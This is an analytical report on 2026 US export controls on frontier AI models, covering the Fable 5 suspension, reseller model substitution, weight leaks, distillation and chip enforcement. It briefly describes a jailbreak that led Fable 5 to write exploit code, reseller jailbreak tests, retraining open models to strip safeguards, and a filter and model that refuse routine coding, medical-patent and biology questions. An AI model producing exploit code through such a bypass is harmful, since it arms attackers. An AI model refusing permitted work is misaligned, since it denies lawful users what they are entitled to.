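- **26 June:** Lutnick drops the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stays restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
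- **30 June:** the government lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

Lutnick's letter cited laws meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort when the company refused.

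Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

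Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the results of these tests. But it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre consider both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the order had to take effect immediately.

### Why Anthropic cut everyone off

The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national*. Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. People could open an account with little more than an email address, and the registration form didn't ask for their nationality, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but a cheap privacy service can disguise it, and even an accurate location would not show that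 an engineer working in San Francisco is a foreign national.

Since April, Anthropic had been asking some users for a photo ID, but a foreign passport wouldn't have proved that a customer was barred from using the models. American export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, and the law firm WSGR notes that the rules do the same for refugees and people granted asylum.

An invented example shows why a provider might prefer to close. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, of whom 800 are foreign nationals, and makes $100 a month from each. A quick check stops 95% of the foreigners and wrongly rejects 10% of the Americans. It lets in A = 180 permitted customers and B = 40 forbidden ones. If each forbidden customer brings an expected penalty of F, and the provider makes m from every customer, staying open pays only when

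F < m(1 + A/B)

Here the limit is $100 × 5.5, or $550. A much better check that let in only one foreigner would raise the limit to about $18,000, but a check that good takes time to build, and the order took effect immediately. Lutnick had also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Few executives would risk prosecution for a few weeks of sales.

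The provider's calculation leaves out most of the harm to customers. A provider that turns away a lawful user loses $100, while the user may lose much more. The order punished Anthropic for serving a forbidden customer but not for refusing a permitted one. This imbalance is the usual cause of over-compliance, or restricting more than the law requires. In the economists' model of prohibition, sellers pass their legal risk on to buyers as a higher price, but Anthropic's customers lost the product instead.

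The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice if officials believed that the jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities. The government can lift a suspension later, but it can't take back a capability once someone has used it. This argument for suspension depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

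The 26 June exemption was easier to comply with because Anthropic had to check only whether a customer was on the government's list, not the nationality of everyone who worked there. An order written that way from the start would have spared the listed organisations two weeks without Mythos 5, but it would not have helped ordinary customers, who weren't on the list.

### What changed when Fable 5 came back

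Anthropic and the government agreed on a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The user sees a notice when this happens, and the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

Some users noticed a difference after Fable 5 returned. A lawyer writing in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* had already found that it tended to decline routine questions about medicine patents, and thought it did so even more afterward. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints about refused biology questions and restricted coding. These are anecdotes, and the order may not explain all of them, because the new filter targeted cybersecurity and Fable 5 had blocked some biology questions since its release.

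The safeguards also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic had required Fable 5 customers from the start to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

Customers couldn't simply move to the best American alternative either. OpenAI first released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. Steptoe's lawyer notes that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

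### Firms with foreign staff and automated systems

American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An email or a shared screen can count as a release, according to Mondaq's *New Guidance For Foreign Employee Export License Applications*. An employer applying for a licence must supply copies of the employee's passport and visa, a CV, and an explanation of the job and the technology involved.

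Ordinary business software makes it difficult to know who is using a model. A Texas company's coding assistant, for example, might switch automatically to the newest Claude model. When an Indian engineer on a work visa asks it to fix a bug, the request goes to Fable 5, though nobody at the company chose that model. An automated agent might also send Fable 5 a batch of customer complaints and save the summaries in a folder that a team in Toronto can read. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that export duties may extend to indirect access by employees, contractors and affiliates, which could include both uses. The law firm advises companies to find every system that can call a controlled model, block or redirect those systems, and record when they did so.

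It is uncertain how much of this exposure is real. Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, not to its customers, and once Anthropic had switched the models off, no customer could break the rule by using them. Customers would face more legal risk under an order that left a model running and expected each of them to exclude its own foreign staff.

Lawyers also doubt that using a model remotely is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the provider hasn't released the technology, because the user gets answers without seeing the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department took a similar view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access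 under export control, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

The government could answer that access to a model might eventually amount to a transfer of the technology, since access makes distillation possible. The Harvard authors find this unconvincing because the rules exempt releasing a program's compiled version to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it.

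Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. "Existential" is a strong word for the loss of a product that had been on sale for three days, when Anthropic's older models were still available. But the complaint illustrates a risk for firms with staff in two countries. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have let some of a firm's staff use the model and barred others.

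An employer that reacts by excluding all foreign staff may also break the law. In an earlier case, the US Justice Department alleged that SpaceX had refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum, and had wrongly cited export rules as the reason. Like Anthropic, the employer has to decide quickly who counts as foreign, and it can be sued for being either too strict or too lax.

### Did customers switch to rivals?

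Competitors quickly advertised that their models were safe from such orders. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promised borderless access. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes both announcements as responses to the order.

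The marketing was probably a response, but the products can't have been. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, and nobody trains a model of that size in a few days. Fugu uses a small model to coordinate other models, so whether it avoids export controls depends on which models it uses.

Usage figures are available from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated each company's share of the text that users sent, measured in tokens:

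| Week in June | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The blogger concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points after the second week, but it had launched Fable 5 that week, so some of the fall might have happened anyway as the novelty wore off. Its share was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch, and its traffic had grown from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. DeepSeek lost 6.8 points over the same month, although nobody had restricted its models.

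The daily figures are more informative, and show that developers moved to Z.ai when it had a better model, not when Fable 5 disappeared. Before Anthropic's shutdown, developers sent Z.ai's older model around 63 billion tokens a day. In the three days after it, they sent between 36 and 50 billion a day. Use of Z.ai's models jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when the company announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day, before settling at about 330 billion. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to 13 June, but the blogger found no traffic for the new model before the 16th. The suspension may still have made developers more willing to try it.

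These figures have other weaknesses. The daily numbers imply that Z.ai already had 1–2% of the traffic in early June, not zero, so its gain was smaller than the table suggests. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, and someone who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 wouldn't show up as a loss for Anthropic. The data stop at the end of June, so they can't show whether the new Z.ai users stayed.

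A company can protect itself by keeping a second model ready, but it has to test that model in advance. Greenberg Traurig adds that the company may need to check the replacement against its promises to customers and its rules on handling data.

### What buyers of resold access receive

People who reach a model through an unofficial reseller can lose it just as suddenly, and they can't be sure they were using that model at all. Zhang and colleagues, mainly at the German research centre CISPA, looked for such resellers in the code that accompanies scientific papers. They began with 92 projects from two 2024 conferences whose code sent requests to commercial language models, and found that 21 used an unofficial service. From these leads, they identified 17 services named in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals.

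Most of the sellers were hard to hold responsible. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A customer who had paid in advance would have had little chance of a refund.

The researchers tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025, checking all eight models that each one sold. The largest loss of quality they reported was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams, the official version answered 83.82% correctly, while the resold versions managed about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, the resold versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than the official one.

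Zhang and colleagues asked each service a fixed set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models to find out which model was answering. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model advertised. Two services that claimed to sell OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for what it claimed was GPT-4o mini, but its answers resembled those of another small Chinese model.

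A failed identity test doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model. The researchers tried their method on honest and dishonest services they had built, and it was right 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of trials, which is too low a rate to explain 11 failures out of 24. But altered instructions or settings could explain some of the mismatches, as with the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company. A dishonest seller would have little reason to make that substitution, so the test may have confused related models.

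Passing the test doesn't guarantee quality either. The test identified the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, even though its medical answers were poor. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but couldn't confirm, that the sellers reduced how much the model reasons before answering, which would save money without changing its style. The three services gave the official answer almost equally often, so they may have shared a supplier.

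Paying more might not get users a better service. The researchers found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy. They concluded that price is no guide to quality, but their sample was too small to support such a firm conclusion. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found suspicious answers more often at cheap resellers.

Four of the 11 failures involved models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models people in China can use without a reseller, so the ban is not the only cause of the problem. A seller can cheat whenever the customer has no easy way to check. Restrictions make checking harder by keeping customers away from the official version, the best comparison for a resold model.

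The risk also reaches people who never bought from a reseller, because a scientist who tests a model's safety through one may publish results about a different model. In one test of harmful requests disguised by scrambled text, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67, so a researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was. With another model and a different attack, one reseller's version scored twice as high as the official one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that repeating the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers would cost between $115,000 and $140,000. The 30% is their assumption, and nobody knows how many of the papers are wrong.

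### Owning a server without the maker's support

The buyer of a smuggled server gets a real machine, but Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called diversion "a recipe for failure", The Standard reported. Nvidia has an interest in discouraging such purchases, but its warning is plausible. The owner has to find an independent repairer who can get parts, and replacement B300 chips are also restricted.

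Many Chinese technology companies also avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions. They can rent it instead, which leaves the owner with the risk that the server will fail, that a better chip will make it less valuable, or that the rules will change. A one-year contract for a B300 server cost 2.28 million yuan at April's peak rent of 190,000 yuan a month, compared with 7 million yuan to buy one.

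The payback time of 37 months at those prices assumes that the server never breaks. If the owner had a 10% chance each year of losing the machine for good, recovering the price would take about 44 months on average, and at 20% a year, about 61 months. These failure rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out electricity and staff. But the results suggest that part of the high rent compensates the owner for that risk, and that a buyer who expects no support from the maker should hesitate to pay 7 million yuan.

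Lawful owners of restricted chips also face risks. Data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies may now need a licence to continue. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that this could reduce both their income and the value of their equipment as security for loans. Banks that lend against this equipment therefore bear some of the risk.

### How far the comparison with bad liquor goes

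During Prohibition, some bootleggers sold industrial alcohol that manufacturers had poisoned, as the law required, to make it undrinkable. The bootleggers didn't always manage to remove the poison, and some of their customers went blind or died. Heroin users face a similar danger when a dealer mixes in fentanyl, which can kill in tiny amounts.

Resold models have the same basic weakness. The seller knows what is in the product, but the buyer doesn't and can't rely on a label, an inspector or a court. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad won't pay extra for good ones, so honest sellers may give up. A reseller can save money by cutting down a model's reasoning, much as a dealer does by diluting a drug.

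Unlike bad liquor, a bad answer from a model doesn't poison anyone by itself, and a programmer often finds out quickly because the code doesn't work. Bad answers are more dangerous when the user can't judge them, as when a patient asks about a medicine. Buyers can also test a model repeatedly without using it up. But a reseller can change the model between one question and the next, which a seller can't do with whisky already sold. A good result today is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform tomorrow.

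Chips are harder to adulterate, but a smuggler can still sell a worn-out server as new, or take the money and deliver nothing. The buyer can switch the server on before paying and measure how fast it runs. This test is better at detecting fakes than machines that will fail in six months.

Lawful sellers are not always open about their products either. Anthropic secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research when it released the model. It reversed the policy within about a day, after researchers and developers protested, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's customers knew whom to complain to, but most customers of the 17 resellers did not.

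## Can a ban hold on model weights that copy at almost no cost?

A ban on model weights can hold as long as the organisations that have the file keep it secret. Once somebody publishes it, another copy costs almost nothing and people will share it for free. The economics of smuggling fits chips fairly well, but it explains little about how published weights spread.

### The price of one more copy

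A server smuggler has to charge enough to cover the servers, including those the authorities seize, and the penalties. Copying a file of model weights costs almost nothing. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and the sender keeps the original. If the police seize a copy, its owner loses only the price of a drive.

The risk of punishment remains, but one sharer can spread it over any number of copies. Suppose someone spends A on hosting and concealment, has a probability q of suffering a penalty worth F, and supplies N people at a cost of c each. The break-even price of a copy is

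c + (A + qF)/N

With invented inputs of c = $1, A = $10,000, q = 0.3 and F = $500,000, a sharer with one customer must charge about $160,000 to break even. The price falls to $161 with 1,000 customers and to $1.16 with a million. With a million customers, doubling the chance of punishment would add 15 cents to the price.

In practice, the price of banned weights tends to zero, because some people share files out of conviction or for fun, and some live where nobody will prosecute them. One person with a file can supply everybody, so arresting 99 sharers out of 100 would not raise the price. The price of smuggled chips, by contrast, has to be high enough to keep less efficient smugglers in business, because no single smuggler can supply the whole market.

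### From one holder to everyone

Before a leak, there is no market in the weights for a ban to restrict. The developer sells the model's answers and keeps the file, so whether the weights leak depends on the developer's security. Sharing the file widely is clearly risky. If each organisation with a copy has a 5% chance of losing control of it in any year, a single holder has a 90% chance of keeping it secret for two years, but ten holders have only a 36% chance that none of them loses it. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent, although one thief might attack several holders in the same way.

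The standard example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023. In February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. Within two weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford group had spent less than $600 training that version to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. In July, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

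A thief may also keep the weights private. A government that steals them for its own use has good reason not to publish them, so everyone else would still lack access. But this kind of theft could be the most important one for the country that imposed the ban.

### What a leak doesn't supply

A downloaded model is useless without chips to run it, and the largest models need a lot of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. At 8-bit precision, each weight takes up one byte, so the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. Using 4-bit precision halves that but loses some accuracy. Models of this size usually use only part of their weights for any one word, but that part keeps changing, so the chips' fast memory has to hold the whole file.

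An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, an H200 has 141 and a B300 has 288. Allowing a fifth extra for working memory, the smallest workable installations are roughly these:

| | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Memory needed | 3.4 TB | 1.7 TB |
| Eight-chip H100 servers | 6 | 3 |
| Eight-chip H200 servers | 3 | 2 |
| Eight-chip B300 servers | 2 | 1 |

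These are minimums, and serving many users or processing long documents takes more. Even the cheapest option in the last row requires a B300 server, which costs at least $400,000 in the United States and several times as much in China. Renting eight B300s costs $42,000 a month at November's American rate of $7.19 per chip-hour.

At these costs, nearly all individuals and most small firms and university groups can't afford to run K3 permanently. A medium-sized company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could, and anyone who needs the model for a single day could rent the chips for about $1,400. The State of AI, a commentary site, complains that K3's capability "stays locked behind the same handful of doors" despite the open weights. Moonshot itself ran out of computing power and stopped accepting new users a few days after the launch, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил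 китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

Smaller models need much less memory. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with 744 billion weights, needs about 450 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, which fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. China already has many of these older servers, which cost a small fraction of the price of a B300 server. Chip controls therefore limit how many people a published model can serve in China, but they can't stop a determined organisation there from running one.

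Lack of skill is a weaker barrier to using leaked weights. After the LLaMA leak, volunteers wrote the missing software in days, and everyone else could copy that too. The developer's updates and support are longer-lasting advantages. The developer keeps improving its own version while the leaked file stays the same, and a hospital or bank will usually want a supplier it can call for help or hold legally responsible. So the developer might lose fewer sales to large companies than one would expect when a free copy is available.

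### The American control on weights

In January 2025 the US government's AI Diffusion Rule added category 4E091 to the export control list and required a licence to send certain closed weights abroad. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains. About 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take a month to perform that many operations.

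American and allied companies could still store their weights in most countries without a licence if the site met specified security standards. Officials would refuse licence applications for China by default. The rule also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips, though Gibson Dunn doubted that all of those companies would learn of the claim or comply with it.

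The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. Both exemptions make sense because a licence requirement would not keep anyone from a file that is free to download. But they also meant that the rule would cover fewer closed models as open models improved. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those results are right, the second exemption would have covered all but a few closed models by the summer of 2026.

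The control was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule remained in the regulations. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement itself counted as a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on rented compute deleted the weights control, 4E091. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so enforcement would probably have affected where they stored the files more than whether they gave them away.

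### Rivals who publish

Even if a developer keeps its own weights secure, a rival can give away the weights of a similar model. Most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in May 2026. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the same two models lagged by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

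These figures measure how long an open model took to match a closed model's earlier results, and that lag depends on the tests used. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. The published lag also starts when a closed model goes on sale. Developers use their models internally before then, so open models are further behind the most advanced model in existence than the figures show.

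Giving away an expensive model can be good business. Scientific American suggests that open weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers, because other companies would run it on theirs. A developer short of chips has more to gain from this than one with plenty, so chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. This is an inference, but it fits Moonshot's decision to turn away new users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models that could change which countries depend on whose technology.

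### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around the secrecy of a model's weights without anyone accessing the file, because a company that sells a model's answers also sells material for training another model. According to CNAS, a rival can have the stronger model invent and solve exercises, write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading is especially valuable for difficult work that takes ability to check, such as whether a program still works after being translated into another programming language.

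Developers use distillation lawfully all the time, often to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaints are about foreign companies that do it through false accounts:

- **February 2026:** Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.
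- **April:** a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, describes "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).
- **July:** Kratsios says the government has information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3.
- **September:** Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed questions from Kimi's users to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own. In one case it counted nearly 300,000 such questions, and it found 5,380 false accounts, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg.

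China's commerce ministry has said such accusations have no factual or legal basis. Anthropic's February post explains how it identified the companies, for instance by matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but the post doesn't include the records. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. All three companies compete with the developers they complain about, but their accounts are detailed and agree with each other. There is therefore fairly good evidence of large-scale use of American models in breach of their terms.

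The claim about Fable and K3 is weaker. Because of the June suspension, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. That leaves time for some late fine-tuning but not for the bulk of K3's training. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers, which suggests that K3 learned from text Claude wrote. It doesn't establish which version of Claude wrote the text or how Moonshot got it, since plenty of Claude's writing is on the public internet. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of published evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

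Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. If he is right, better hardware explains part of K3's performance, and distillation explains less of it.

The hardest question is how much distillation contributes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this exceeds, by orders of magnitude, the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples thought to have gone into DeepSeek's R1 model, but a third would be only 8 to 21 times as much. The bigger problem with the comparison is that DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If those were of average length, they came to roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which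 had a far larger share of the exchanges.

Companies' use of distillation is evidence that it is useful, but it doesn't show that their models depend on it. CNAS argues that distillation would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it weren't paying off, but companies would spend the money even for a modest improvement. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens cost $4 million, and resellers charge far less. A leading training run costs hundreds of millions.

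Properly measuring how much distilled data helps would require training the same model twice, with and without that data, and outsiders lack the data and the money to do this. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Kratsios concedes that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

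Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, looking for suspicious patterns of questions, or selling to fewer people, but each measure makes the product less useful to honest customers. Distillers can also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Once a developer publishes a distilled model, others can distil from it without an American account.

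### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried before to stop software from leaving the country. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the 1990s companies could generally export products only with keys of 40 bits or so. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one from Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers.

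Stronger software was already abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its export restrictions on ordinary commercial encryption products and on published source code.

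The controls did affect companies that had something to lose by breaking them. Netscape and Microsoft gave foreign customers browsers with weaker encryption for years, and most people used whatever encryption their browser came with. The old export-grade keys were still a security risk in 2015, when researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites into using them. By then the keys were easy to break.

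Secrecy protects closed weights better than it protected encryption. A competent team abroad could write its own encryption program from published mathematics and run it on any personal computer, whereas reproducing a frontier model takes a great deal of money and thousands of chips. Once weights are published, however, they can't be recalled, as was true of the encryption program PGP.

### Music and film

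Copyright owners have spent 25 years fighting the spread of files that anyone can copy for free, and economists have measured some of the results. In January 2012 the US authorities shut down Megaupload, a large file-storage site. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared film sales in 12 countries and found that sales grew more after the shutdown where more people had used the site. They estimated that the shutdown raised studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5%.

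The result was different in Germany, where the police closed the streaming site kino.to in June 2011. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed people's browsing afterwards and found that piracy fell only briefly. Users moved to other sites, and few turned to licensed services. The pirate market ended up divided among more sites, which may have made it harder to attack again.

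British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites rather than shutting them down. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) found no increase in lawful viewing after a block on The Pirate Bay alone in 2012. When the courts blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, the affected users increased their use of paid services by 7 to 12%. Pirated films were free throughout, so the larger blocks probably worked because they made free copies harder to find, and enough people preferred paying for a subscription to searching.

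People will pay for something they could copy free only if there is a convenient way to buy it. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) estimate that piracy of the American network NBC's programmes rose by about 11% when it withdrew them from Apple's iTunes store at the end of 2007. Commercial pirates also need a way to collect money. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) bought medicines, fake watches and software from sellers who advertised by spam, and found that a handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the goods advertised. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) found that persistent complaints to the card networks could stop such sellers from taking card payments.

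Pressure on payment firms would not affect people who share weights for free. Hosts are a better target, because a model as large as K3 needs servers that most users will rent rather than buy. CNAS notes that American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The government could order these companies to stop, but that would reduce the use of Chinese models in America without affecting the use of leaked American models in China.

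Film studios fighting piracy also have a different aim from governments restricting model weights. A studio benefits if better lawful supply turns a tenth of pirates into paying customers. Better lawful supply doesn't help a government keep a model from a foreign army, because the government doesn't want the army to have the model even if it would pay.

### Should developers publish at all?

The main argument against publishing powerful weights is that nobody can undo it. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could not have switched it off in June. A developer that discovers a flaw a month after release cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and researchers have shown many times that this takes little effort.

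Supporters of openness reply that defenders benefit as well. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and security researchers can examine the model directly. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications whose methods required access to a model's weights. People who have their own copy also cannot lose access overnight, the way Fable 5's customers did. And if one developer withholds its weights, people who want an open model can download a rival's.

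That last argument depends on how good the rival is. Withholding a model prevents very little and sacrifices its benefits if a comparable one is already public. But if the new model is well ahead, the argument fails, because publication gives everyone abilities that nobody could previously download. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, took a similar view in 2024, advising officials to track the difference between open and closed models and reconsider their approach if the risks passed specified thresholds.

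Defenders may also gain more from getting a model before attackers do than from open publication. Publication gives both sides the model on the same day, while repairing the flaws it finds can take months. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 gave its partners time to repair their systems before others had a comparable tool. That lead would end when an open-weight equivalent appears, perhaps about six months later.

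## What does enforcement cost, and does it deter?

Nobody can take back published weights, so a government that wants to keep AI from a foreign rival mostly has to police chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security does this with fewer than 200 special agents, who cover all controlled exports. At April 2026 prices, a smuggler facing a fine of twice the server's cost could have expected to profit unless the chance of paying the fine was above 29%. Nobody knows the true chance, but it is probably lower.

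### The Bureau's budget and its fines

David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). He said the Bureau had about $191 million in funding and that its penalties and related recoveries came to roughly $278 million in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025 (Mangalorean, *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*). A committee member said the Bureau had only 11 officers checking on exported goods abroad.

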